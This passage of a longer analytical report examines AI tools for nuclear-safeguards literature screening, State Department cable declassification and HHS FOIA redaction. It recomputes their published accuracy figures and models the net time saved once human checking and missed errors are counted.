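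The IAEA has also built its own prototypes. Parada and colleagues describe one that ranks new documents by predicted relevance and another that sorts them by the part of the fuel cycle they concern. NukeLM's subject categories match those parts only loosely. *NuclearQA* (2023) is a set of questions that researchers wrote by hand to test a model's nuclear knowledge.

General-purpose models have since made it cheap to read technical papers in bulk. NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), from the University of Virginia, estimates that summarizing 100,000 technical papers with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $2,000, or two cents a paper. The researchers also trained smaller models to imitate its summaries, and report that these models can run on one consumer graphics card without an internet connection. Running offline is appealing because an analyst's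 queries reveal which countries and technologies the agency is worried about.

NukeLM's approach may still be useful. A 2025 workshop summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, advises the agency to consider smaller, more transparent models for classifying and retrieving text. The agency still lacks some basic capabilities. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) asks outside partners for help handling many languages on a network cut off from the internet, and converting documents in various formats into usable text.

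### AJAX and the trail back to the source

If an analyst concludes that a state has hidden nuclear work, the state will probably dispute it. The analyst then has to show which document supports each step of the argument, and saying that a model flagged the document won't be enough. The IAEA must also be able to show that its methods are technically sound and unbiased. Analysts now record their assumptions and cite a source for each claim by hand, which takes a lot of time.

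AJAX, another tool from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, answers an analyst's question and looks for the passage that supports the answer. In *Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt (AJAX)*, Wilson, Duskin and colleagues (2021) tested it on facts they made up.

The researchers began with a public collection of more than 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. They "salted" some of these with sentences that linked a person or place to an item, such as a gas centrifuge part. The items came from lists for nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel, centrifuges and methamphetamine, plus a list of unrelated words headed "silly stuff". In some trials they also added "pepper", sentences that mentioned an item without the person or place, to check that the model wasn't just responding to words that appeared near each other.

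The team then trained BERT, a Google language model, on the altered text and had it fill in blanks. When the blank was the place where someone made a "bellows seal", the trained model gave "Boston", the answer in the planted sentence, a probability of 84%. The original BERT's best guess was "Mt", at 13%. Across the experiments, the trained model included the right answer among its ten most likely answers much more often than the original did, and the pepper did not hurt its performance. But the original model had never seen the planted facts, so the comparison shows only that training can store a fact in the model. It does not show that the model can answer questions about real nuclear programs.

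The tests of source-finding are more informative. The software returns the paragraph most similar to the question, and the team tried three ways of representing the texts:

| Share of questions for which the top paragraph held the answer | Original text | Salted text |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matching words, with rare words counting more) | 91% | 100% |
| Averaged BERT output | 74% | 27% |
| Sentence-BERT (trained to compare sentences) | 91% | 82% |

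The original text had 182 questions with one correct paragraph each. The salted text had 85 questions and 160 paragraphs, of which 32 were correct for any given question. Picking a paragraph at random would therefore have succeeded 20% of the time, and averaged BERT output did only slightly better, at 27%. Plain word matching got everything right, probably because the planted sentences used the same words as the questions, which real papers seldom do. Wilson and colleagues expected the task to become much harder with all 20,000 paragraphs included.

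Another weakness in AJAX's design is that it searches for a passage matching the question separately from producing the answer. The analyst can check the passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, and the two can conflict. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2022) described the tool as still in its early stages.

Many newer systems reverse the order, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software first finds relevant passages in a library and then gives them to a language model along with the question. Parada and colleagues note that staff can update the library without retraining the model, and that users can see which passages the model was given. The IAEA has advertised for an engineer to build such systems on its own premises.

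A citation only shows the analyst where to look. The model may misread the passage, or supply an answer when the library doesn't contain one. The IAEA's workshop summary calls this the problem of "Knowing When You Don't Know". Someone still has to read the source, and any estimate of the time the tool saves should subtract the time spent reading.

### Turning text into places

Analysts often need to know where something is happening so they can order a satellite image or plan an inspection. In 2025 a team at Argonne National Laboratory tested how well language models identify locations in open text, and what could make the results more reliable. The laboratory's paper, *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, identifies three sources of error: ambiguous place names, imprecise descriptions and misinformation.

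A model that confuses Hyderabad in India with Hyderabad in Pakistan, for example, assigns a laboratory to the wrong country, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The phrase "a site south of the city" could cover hundreds of square kilometers, so any exact coordinates a model returns for it are made up.

The Argonne team compared the models' answers with authoritative geographic data, applied further validation steps and had people review the results. A good place-name database lists both Hyderabads, and the rest of the document often shows which one the author meant. But a database can't expose a report that deliberately names a real but wrong town, so an analyst needs a second source, such as an image of the site, to catch the deception.

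The team concluded that the models could speed up the work considerably but their output needs systematic checking. Its abstract doesn't give error rates before or after the corrections, or say how long the work took. Without those figures, an office can't tell whether checking a location takes less time than finding it by hand.

### Screening trade records

Nuclear programs also need equipment, and much of it has ordinary uses. The same customs code covers a vacuum pump for a food factory and one for an enrichment plant. *Machine Learning For Detecting Nuclear-related Strategic Trade* (Nelson, 2021) gives this dual use as one reason sensitive shipments are hard to spot. These shipments also make up a tiny part of world trade, and customs codes match the lists of controlled goods poorly. *Machine Learning Applications in Nonproliferation* (Withorne, 2020) examines machine learning as a supplement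 to existing controls.

In C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021), two American nonprofits, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, applied machine learning and other methods to public trade data. They searched more than four million transactions and found ten new entities that ended up on a US Department of Commerce list, according to Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*.

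Those ten are real finds rather than scores on a test set, and nothing in the work on technical literature comes as close to showing a practical result. But the count doesn't show how many false leads people had to rule out, or whether investigators with ordinary search tools would have found the same ten.

### Classification scores and analysts' results

None of these studies reports a trial in which analysts with a tool found more than analysts without it, or finished sooner. The IAEA's workshop summary says that AI is already making the agency more efficient and effective at prioritizing open-source information, but gives no figures. The abstract of *The IAEA's Innovative Approach* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) reports that machine learning has improved collection and review, also without figures. The agency's staff are well placed to know and may be right, but outsiders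 have no way to tell how large the benefit is.

Classification scores can't replace such a trial, because analysts already have search strings, and a new tool's value to them depends on which relevant papers it finds that those searches miss. If the existing searches find 85% of the relevant papers, a tool with a recall of 80% could add the remaining 15% or nothing, depending on the overlap. Burke and colleagues compared NukeLM with other language models, not with the queries that fuel-cycle experts had spent years refining.

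The University of Virginia researchers found that several common automatic measures gave higher scores to summaries that copied text word for word than to better summaries that synthesized the material. An agency that relied on those measures to choose a system could pick the worse one.

A direct trial could use a country whose once-secret program is now well documented. Two groups of analysts would get the papers and trade records that were available before the program was discovered, and the same number of hours, but only one group would have the tool. The organizers would count the relevant items each group found, the false leads it pursued and the time it spent checking. Today's language models were probably trained on the history of any well-known program, so the tool might find relevant items by recognizing the names of scientists and front companies from that history. To prevent this,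 the organizers would have to disguise those names or choose an obscure case.

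## Declassifying diplomatic cables at the US State Department

The US State Department tested a screening model on a large set of diplomatic cables, the formal messages between Washington and US posts abroad. Its staff were reading the same cables anyway, and the department published counts of where the model and staff agreed. The makers of nuclear search tools have not run such a test. The rare items here are the cables that must stay secret, so a miss means declassifying one of them by mistake.

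An executive order declassifies historically valuable records automatically after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review program, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that his staff review more than 100,000 cables a year and will face over 650,000 a year by 2030. In FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*, three other officials report a team of about six reviewers and a load of 112,000 to 133,000 cables for each year from 1995 to 1997.

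Six people working 1,800 hours a year would each have to decide on 10 to 12 cables an hour to keep up with that load. At 650,000 cables, they would have one minute for each. The officials say the team can't read everything in most years even now, so it starts with the cables most likely to need protection. A cable that nobody reaches by the deadline loses its protection by default. The old method therefore also let some secrets through, at a rate nobody has measured.

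### Training on past decisions

Eric Stein, then in charge of the department's records, noticed that reviewers declassified 98% to 99% of what they read each year. At a public meeting on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which people request government records, he described the project that followed (National Archives, OGIS, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* transcript, 2023). The project aimed to cut twelve months of review to a few weeks, according to its charter, reproduced in Stein's *Using Machine Learning for Document Reviews and Searches* (2023).

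Five data scientists built the model in three months, starting in October 2022. They trained a classifier on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. They tested it on cables from 1997, which staff were reviewing at the same time. The first runs classified only 50% to 60% of the cables correctly, and some of the oddest results came from faults in the stored data. Cables were a good place to start because they share the same headers, tags and captions.

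The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the cable resembles those that reviewers chose to withhold. In the 1997 test, the team set a score below 0.01 to mean "declassify" and a score above 0.90 to mean "withhold". Everything in between counted as "unsure" and would go to a person.

### The 1997 test

The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), the slides from the same meeting, gives results for 78,023 cables. Figures marked "about" are calculated from its statement that 3.47% of the cables were truly exempt, meaning reviewers had withheld them.

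| | Model: declassify | Model: unsure | Model: withhold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers declassified | 48,361 | about 26,790 | 164 | about 75,320 |
| Reviewers withheld | 346 | about 1,640 | 719 | about 2,710 |
| Total | 48,707 | 28,433 | 883 | 78,023 |

The model made a decision on 49,590 cables and matched the reviewers on 98.97% of them. This rate is less impressive than it seems because nearly all cables can be declassified. A rule that declassified all 78,023 cables would have matched the reviewers on 96.53%. The department reported this baseline alongside the model's result.

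Even this comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because the baseline covers the whole batch and the 98.97% covers only the cables on which the model was confident. On those 49,590 cables, declassifying everything would have achieved 97.85% agreement. The model cut the number of disagreements by about half, from 1,065 to 510, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than "99% agreement" suggests.

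Recall on the cables that had to stay secret is the most important measure. The department did not publish it, but it can be calculated from the department's counts. Reviewers withheld about 2,710 cables, and the model marked 346 of these for declassification. If people decide every other cable correctly, the combined system catches about 87% of the cables that had to stay secret and misses 13%. Most of that 87% depends on human reviewers, because the model itself identified only 719 of these cables, or 27%, and marked another 61% as unsure for people to decide.

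The model wrongly declassified 346 cables and wrongly withheld 164. When it made a confident decision about a cable that reviewers had withheld, it was wrong about one time in three. Charlston calls the model overprotective because it was right on 99.29% of the cables it would declassify and only 81.43% of those it would withhold, and a member of the FOIA committee read the slides the same way. The model still made more errors in declassifying because it marked far more cables for declassification than for withholding.

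RAND's gain, which is recall divided by the share of items flagged, is a fairer measure of the model's value. If the unsure and withheld piles count as flagged, a reviewer would read 38% of the batch and find 87% of the secret cables, 2.3 times as many as in a random 38%. About one in 12 flagged cables was secret, compared with one in 141 unflagged cables. Reviewers who start with the cables most likely to be secret would also find more than they would by reading at random, perhaps many more, but the department has not published a comparison with that method.

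Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor on the committee, asked Stein about the errors. A system that is 98% accurate on a million documents makes 20,000 mistakes, he said, and one of them could end up in the *Washington Post*. At the 1997 rates, a year with 650,000 cables would produce about 2,900 wrong decisions to declassify. Stein replied that people make mistakes too, that staff check records again before posting them, and that the alternative might be to release nothing. He could have argued more strongly that the alternative, under the executive order, is to let unread cables lose their protection at the deadline.

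### When the reviewers are wrong

All these error rates depend on the reviewers' decisions being correct. Stein told the committee that his team had assumed the decisions in the training data were correct, and that this was a risk. David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, said that when reviewers rechecked cables on which they had disagreed with the model, they sided with the model in many cases. Some of the 346 cables may therefore have been safe to declassify, which would put the true recall above 87%, but the department has not said how many.

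A secret that both the reviewer and the model miss is harder to find, because the cable counts as an agreement and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Since the model learned from the same team's decisions, it may well repeat the team's habitual oversights. Measuring how often this happens would require a fresh review of cables that both had cleared, ideally by people who don't know the earlier decisions.

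### The live review of the 1998 cables

In 2023 the department used the model on the 121,536 cables from 1998, as Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*.

1. *First prediction.* The model marked 72,891 cables for declassification and 1,427 for withholding. It was unsure about 47,218, or 39%.
2. *First check.* Reviewers read all 1,427 cables that the model wanted to withhold and a random 1,587 of those it would declassify, which together made up about 2.5% of the batch. They agreed with 86.9% of the first group and 99.9% of the second.
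3. *Retraining.* The data scientists retrained the model on the results. It now marked 91% of the cables for declassification and 1% for withholding, and was unsure about 8%. Some of that change came from reviewers working through the unsure pile by hand.
4. *Second check.* Reviewers agreed with 99.5% of a sample of 2,037 cables that the model would declassify, but with only 58.1% of 405 that it would withhold.

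By the end, human reviewers had decided whether to declassify 20% of the cables, and the department had accepted the model's decision to declassify the other 80%. Reviewers made or confirmed every decision to withhold a cable.

Stehle and colleagues report that 98% of one year's cables were ultimately declassified and 2% were exempted. These figures don't measure accuracy, and they cover only the State Department's own information. If a cable contains a CIA report, for example, the CIA has to decide whether to release that part, so the public may be able to read fewer than 98% of the cables. Stein said the model was not very successful at spotting other agencies' material because it had far fewer examples to learn from.

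The second check allows a rough estimate of recall for 1998. Reviewers disagreed with about ten of the 2,037 sampled declassifications. At that rate, about 500 of the roughly 97,000 cables that the department declassified based on the model's predictions should have stayed secret. Reviewers withheld about 2,400, so recall was about 83%, though sampling error alone could put it between 73% and 91%. Stehle and colleagues instead report an overall accuracy of 99%, plus or minus one point, but declassifying every cable would have been 98% accurate.

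Retraining also seems to have led to more mistakes. In the first check, reviewers disagreed with only one or two of the 1,587 declassifications. The rate of disagreement rose after the model began to declassify 91% of the batch instead of 60%. The numbers are small, but a model that decides harder cases will normally make more mistakes.

Of the 405 cables that the model would have withheld, reviewers agreed on 58.1% and wanted to declassify the rest, about 170. Stehle and colleagues trace this to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and say that the department fixed the problem by going over the policy with them. If so, the model's decisions matched the policy more closely than the reviewers' did, and the review was useful mainly because someone investigated the disagreement. The 99.5% agreement on declassifications is also somewhat less reliable, because reviewers who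 were too willing to declassify would have approved the model's declassifications too easily.

### What the published figures measure

Officials and reporters have quoted different figures. Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, then the department's chief data scientist, told the FOIA committee that the model had reached "around 96%" agreement, and Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* repeated that figure. Federal News Network quoted Stein as saying 97%. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, which Microsoft paid for, gives 97% to 99%.

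| Figure | Batch and stage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% agreement | 1997 test | Unclear; the nearest figure on the slides is the 96.53% for declassifying everything |
| 97% agreement | 1997 test | Match with reviewers; officials haven't said on which cables |
| 97–99% agreement | 1997 test | The department's official range; the top end fits the 98.97% on cables the model decided |
| 99.5% agreement | 1998, second check | Match on 2,037 cables that the model would declassify |
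| Over 60% less labor | First year of use | Labor saved, after counting the data scientists' time |
| 63% less work | 1997 test | Share of cables the model decided (63.56%), a potential saving |
| 80% less work | 1998, final result | Share of cables declassified on the model's decision |

The department also used the 63% figure for the 1998 cables in its official FOIA report for 2023, although the counts for that year come to about 61%. The three officials writing in FedScoop put the potential saving at over 65%, which doesn't match any published count.

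Of these figures, only Charlston's "over 60 percent" comes close to measuring net time saved, because it accounts for the data scientists' hours. The 80% is a share of cables, but Stehle and colleagues treat it as a share of time. The cables left for people are the difficult ones, which probably take longer to review. If they took twice as long as the rest, the time saved would be about 67%.

The gain is also measured against a team that reads every cable, which the real team seldom managed, so part of it is better coverage rather than fewer hours. Better coverage may be worth more to the department, but it doesn't free staff. Stein did report some freed time, saying that the same number of people had been able to take on other work. The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* puts the saving at about half a year's work. The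 Partnership is the nonprofit that ran the AI course where Stein got the idea.

Stein put the cost of developing and training the tool at $400,000. The officials cited in FedScoop forecast that it would save almost $8 million in labor over ten years. If that forecast is roughly right, the savings will far exceed the initial cost, though the model will need retraining and checking every year.

### How much should people still read?

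The department's best argument for the model is that nobody has proposed a realistic way for people to read 650,000 cables a year, let alone the 12 million classified emails the department produced in 2018. Officials also say that the model makes decisions more consistent. Stein recalled a record that one reviewer wanted to withhold entirely and another thought the department could release. A model treats identical text the same way, but it will also repeat a mistake in every cable with the same wording.

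The third argument is that people still make the hard decisions when the model is used. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, a University of Maryland center that works on declassification for the Department of Defense, goes further, stating in its slides that declassification "is — and must remain — inherently human-centric" and that technology could assist reviewers but will never replace them. Speakers from the laboratory and the Defense Department repeated the point at a 2024 meeting, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024).

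The laboratory objects to models that give a score without a reason, and proposes a separate small model for each exemption in an agency's declassification guide. In a demonstration on Vietnam-era records, one rule looks for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm and another for references to neutral countries. The software highlights each matching passage and shows which rule it triggered. It could apply simple exemptions, such as a list of forbidden keywords, automatically, while others would always need a person. The laboratory also suggests adding these reasons to the State Department's scores, so that a reviewer who opens an "unsure" cable would see which exemption might apply. That could save time on the cables that take longest to review, but the slides give no accuracy or timing results.

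State Department officials describe their own system in similar terms. Charlston writes that human experts exercise final judgment, but the department declassified most of the 1998 cables without anyone reading them. People checked every cable the model marked for withholding, which guards against needless secrecy. To catch cables that should have stayed secret, they also reviewed those the model was unsure about and a random sample of about 2% of the declassifications. This is a reasonable way to use limited reading time, but "final judgment" overstates the role people played.

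The National Security Archive, a private research group that requests and publishes declassified records, worries more about excessive secrecy. Its *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) welcomed the project and asked which decisions the model learns from. The group noted that agencies release more information in about a third of appeals, and that an independent panel overrules their declassification decisions 70% of the time. A model trained on initial decisions would learn to withhold material that the government later has to release.

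Those rates come from disputed cases, so they don't show that 70% of all withholding decisions are wrong. The question is still a good one because reviewers withheld few cables, and each one has a large effect on what the model learns. At the FOIA meeting, Lauren Harper of the Archive asked whether a related project learned from contested records. Stein said it didn't yet, but called the suggestion a great idea. However, adding appeals would correct the model only toward release, since requesters appeal when an agency withholds a document and hardly ever when it releases one.

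Old decisions also go out of date. Stein warned that a subject can become sensitive again overnight, and a model trained on decisions from 2020 and 2021 cannot account for that change. To address this, the department has reviewers check a sample each year and retrains the model when they disagree with its decisions too often.

### The program in 2026

The department now routinely uses the model in its cable review. By June 2024 it had run the model on 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) states that staff used the model on the 1999 cables in 2024 and were still posting the 1997 cables online. The first 1997 cables, released in 2023, included a report on infighting in the Bulgarian Socialist Party and a summary of a meeting between Madeleine Albright and Nelson Mandela.

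Timothy Kootz, who now oversees this work, says in Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026) that the tools review cables faster and more consistently than a human team. He expects the number of cables to grow fivefold and hopes to handle them without a matching increase in staff. He spoke on a panel sponsored by a document-review software vendor and gave no new error rates.

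Progress beyond cables has been slower. The department began testing the model on memos and other files in 2023, and in its 2025 report it still described the work on other kinds of records as exploratory. Emails are harder because they have no standard format and can include any kind of attachment.

The department has also reduced the amount of review required. In June 2026, it widened a waiver that lets other agencies release certain State Department information from 2006 or earlier without consulting it first (Powers, 2026, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*). The waiver doesn't solve the model's difficulty with other agencies' secrets in State Department cables. Solving that would require similar waivers from those agencies or better training data.

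The department does not appear to have published an error table like the one for 1997 for any later batch. A requester has filed a FOIA request for the department's safety assessments and internal audits of the program (Bergin, *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*).

### The Kennedy files and a test on secrecy levels

The government has published much less about its best-known use of AI in declassification. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told a technology conference that AI had helped her office release tens of thousands of pages on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert. She said the work was much faster than when people had to look at every page (Associated Press, in The Week, *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*, 2025). The Independent reported that the software could search for details that might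 be sensitive for living relatives, and The Hill's *Gabbard* adds that it helped determine which documents should stay classified.

These reports include no figures for hours saved or error rates, and no account of what people checked afterward. It is also unclear how much of the work was automated. Gabbard's office (ODNI, 2025) had announced that staff manually scanned and uploaded more than 10,000 pages of the Robert Kennedy files. That work was digitizing paper, which AI would not have sped up much. Outsiders can at least use the State Department's slides to calculate what the model missed.

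In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working with an Air Force AI program, used declassified government records to train models to tell whether a document had been Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Their best model, DeBERTa, found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents, which were the rare class. Older methods had about the same overall accuracy but found fewer Top Secret documents.

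They also report a macro F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that never predicted "Top Secret" would score zero on that class, which makes up a third of the average. A macro F1 score for the State Department would give its withheld cables half the weight, instead of 3.47%.

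The 70% is not directly comparable with the 87% from the 1997 cables, because the 87% includes secrets the model left for people to find. The tasks also differ, since Gelbard and Hamilton's models predicted the level officials had originally assigned, while the State Department has to judge whether a cable is still sensitive 25 years later. The researchers worked from imperfect scans and had to guard against classification stamps left in the text, which would have revealed the answer. They caution that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain.

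## Redacting public records and counting the time saved

The State Department's model sorts whole cables, but most requests under the Freedom of Information Act require decisions about parts of a document, because a single email can contain both public and legally protected text. The agency must then redact, or black out, the protected passages and release the rest.

Congress wrote nine exemptions into the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), according to the Justice Department's guide to the act. Three come up repeatedly in work on AI redaction: Exemption 4 for trade secrets and confidential business information, Exemption 5 for material including officials' deliberations before a decision, and Exemption 6 for personal privacy. Agencies cite privacy most often, but deliberative text usually takes far more time and expertise, according to FOIA experts consulted for *Decision support for detecting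 sensitive text in government records* (Branting, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

An agency can't withhold a whole page because one line is exempt. The Freedom of Information Act requires it to release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record, as Justice Department guidance stresses. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must also show how much it deleted and, if technically feasible, where. Since 2016, it has also had to foresee actual harm from disclosure before withholding information, unless another law forbids the release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* reproduces the clause. So someone who identifies a sentence as deliberative still has to judge whether releasing it would cause harm.

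Redaction software flags passages much as screening software flags documents, and it can make the same two kinds of error. It can miss a protected passage, in which case the agency may release a patient's address, or it can flag too much, and the agency may withhold something the public has a right to read. People tend to discover a released address and blame someone for it, but they seldom discover a needless redaction, because the requester can't see the redacted text.

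Agencies want help because they are far behind. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives them 20 business days to respond to a request. Mother Jones' *Why We're Suing RFK Jr* (2026) puts the average at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at 490 days. The magazine is suing the department, so it isn't a neutral source, but official figures also show agencies falling further behind. According to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), 25 large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff in a year while their backlogs grew by 27%. At HHS, staff fell from 406 to 333 and the backlog rose from 12,685 requests to 18,360, according to OGIS's *Appendix B* (2026).

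In an early 2025 survey, 18.6% of agencies said they used AI or machine learning in FOIA work. OGIS encourages more agencies to explore the technology but says it can't replace a professional's judgment about exemptions and harm.

### The Health and Human Services pilot

HHS published details of its own system in late November 2026, on the day it launched a searchable website of government records. According to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*, the department calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

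The system takes in records in many formats, identifies duplicates, helps judge whether each record answers the request, and proposes redactions with a reason for every one. Human analysts review and approve all of its suggestions, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the fact sheet that gives these results:

| Material | Machine time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1,102 documents, 13,089 pages, 148,813 redactions | 8 hours 4 minutes | about 1,620 pages an hour |
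| 13,456 documents, 44,811 pages | 19 hours 16 minutes | about 2,330 pages an hour |
| Spreadsheet of 17,457 cells | 2 minutes 29 seconds | about 117 cells a second |
| 231,457 spreadsheet cells | "a few days" | not given |

At the speed of the smaller spreadsheet job, the larger one would have taken 33 minutes. The fact sheet lists both under the heading "Weeks of work done in less than an hour," but the heading is accurate for only one. Some cells held narratives of more than 1,100 words, so the system may have had much more to read. Whatever the reason, the speed measured on one kind of record is a poor guide to the speed on another.

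One of HHS's two claims about accuracy is that the system left no name, personal address or identifying number unredacted in the pages that people manually reviewed from the 13,089-page batch. This covers only the risk of releasing personal details, and a system that blacked out every word would also pass. The system made more than 11 redactions a page, which raises the question of how many were necessary.

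The department doesn't say how many pages people reviewed or how it chose them. If reviewers checked 100 random pages and found no missed details, the share of pages with a missed detail could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 390 pages in the batch. If they checked 1,000 random pages and found none, the limit would fall to about 0.3%, or 39 pages. Neither limit holds if someone picked the pages because they looked easy.

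The other claim is that records submitted for review have had an error rate below 5%. HHS does not define an error. In this batch, a 5% rate would mean about 7,400 wrong redactions, about 650 pages with a mistake, or about 55 documents with a mistake, depending on what HHS counted. It is also unclear whether a needless redaction counts as an error, and whether the department measured the rate before or after analysts made corrections.

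Requiring human approval should prevent some needless redactions, because analysts see every passage the system proposes to black out. Someone also has to read the unmarked text to catch names the system missed.

### How long the checking takes

At an assumed one minute a page, one person would need about 218 hours, or 27 eight-hour working days, to read the 13,089 pages. The larger batch would take 747 hours. One minute is short for these pages because it allows only about five seconds per redaction, even with no time spent on the rest of the text. In those five seconds, the analyst must decide whether an exemption applies and whether disclosure would cause harm.

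An analyst working alone would have to approve each page in 2.2 seconds to finish the smaller batch in the eight hours the machine took. Either the time saved is far smaller than the machine's speed suggests, or approval involves much less than a full reading.

Approving redactions with little review can be reasonable. If a third of the redactions cover the same phone number, an analyst can approve all of those with one decision. A list of patients also needs less thought per redaction than an email about drug policy. But HHS has not described how its analysts approve suggested redactions, or how long it takes them.

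The pilot could also save time without anyone rushing. HHS describes two levels of review and wants the system to speed up the first, which people used to do. If a second person was going to check every page anyway, that check adds no new hours, and the office saves most of the first reader's time. But the second reader would be checking a machine's work instead of a colleague's, and might need longer to catch unfamiliar mistakes.

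Every year, federal agencies must answer a Justice Department questionnaire that asks them to estimate, if possible, how much time and money automation has saved. In its 2026 answer, HHS described the pilot's aims and gave no estimate. The later fact sheet predicts savings of "months of processing time" and millions of dollars, but doesn't show how the department calculated them.

### Net time saved and the cost of escaped errors

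Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that most claims about time saved rely on measurements that end too early. The title comes from a story about Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors and then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking it. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved more time. On the ledger view, the extra 28 minutes are only borrowed, because someone else will have to deal with the two errors left in the brief.

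For redaction, the full account can be written as

*S* = *T* − (*P* + *V* + *R*) − *c* × (*E*₁ − *E*₀),

where

- *T* is the time the work takes without AI;
- *P*, *V* and *R* are the human hours spent preparing, checking and correcting with AI;
- *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the numbers of errors that escape with and without AI;
- *c* is the time that each escaped error costs later.

The part before the last minus sign is the net time saved. The part after it is the work that missed errors cause later, through appeals, lawsuits and letters to people whose details were released. If AI use reduces the number of missed errors, that part becomes a further saving.

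Few offices know *c*, the time needed to fix an error, so Lijo suggests reporting the break-even cost, which is the net time saved divided by the number of extra errors. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

The next table applies this to the 13,089 pages. All the inputs except the page and redaction counts are assumptions: three minutes a page to redact by hand, 20 hours of preparation, 5% of the machine's redactions wrong, 20 seconds to correct each error found, and 500 errors that would have gone unnoticed anyway.

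| | Careful check | Quick approval |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per page | 1 minute | 15 seconds |
| Share of wrong redactions caught | 90% | 25% |
| Hours without AI | 654 | 654 |
| Hours preparing, checking and correcting | 275 | 85 |
| Net time saved | 379 hours (58%) | 570 hours (87%) |
| Extra errors that escape | about 240 | about 5,080 |
| Break-even cost per error | 93 minutes | 7 minutes |

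If each missed error takes up half an hour of staff time later, the careful office still saves about 257 hours overall, while the quick one loses almost 2,000, even though quick approval saves much more time at first. Many needless redactions will take no further staff time because nobody challenges them, but the public still loses access to the information. Hours also can't measure the harm when an agency publishes someone's medical history, since no amount of staff time will undo that.

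A faster machine would hardly change either column, because people do nearly all of the remaining work. Lijo makes the same point with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, even an instant and perfect model can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster. OpenAI had announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, but that figure counted only the model's time.

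The same caution applies to a contractor's claim that AI makes the search for evidence in veterans' benefit files nine times faster. If searching takes 40% of the time spent on a claim, a ninefold speedup cuts the total by about 36%. If it takes 25%, the cut is about 22%. Time spent checking the results would reduce either saving. No independent measurement of the speedup or count of the evidence missed appears to be public. The count could matter more, because a veteran may lose a benefit over one overlooked medical record.

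### What happens when a checker expects few errors

How much checking is enough depends on how often the machine is wrong. Lijo treats checking as a search for one hidden error. If finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs, and *R* the minutes needed to repair one. A worker who minimizes total time should then check for

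*V* = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*),

and should not check at all if *q* is below *q*†. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts have an error, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough.

Surprisingly, the share of errors that escape is 0.85% in both cases. As the AI improves, a sensible worker checks just enough less to cancel the gain in quality. In this model, better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of errors that escape, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

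A worker who trusts the machine too much does worse. If the drafts have errors ten times as often as the worker believes, measured working time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, but a full accounting gives a loss of 33.5 minutes. Distrusting the machine by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes. The formulas assume at most one error per draft and no false alarms, which doesn't fit a page with 11 redactions. However, Lijo proves that overtrust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors under a wide range of assumptions about how people search.

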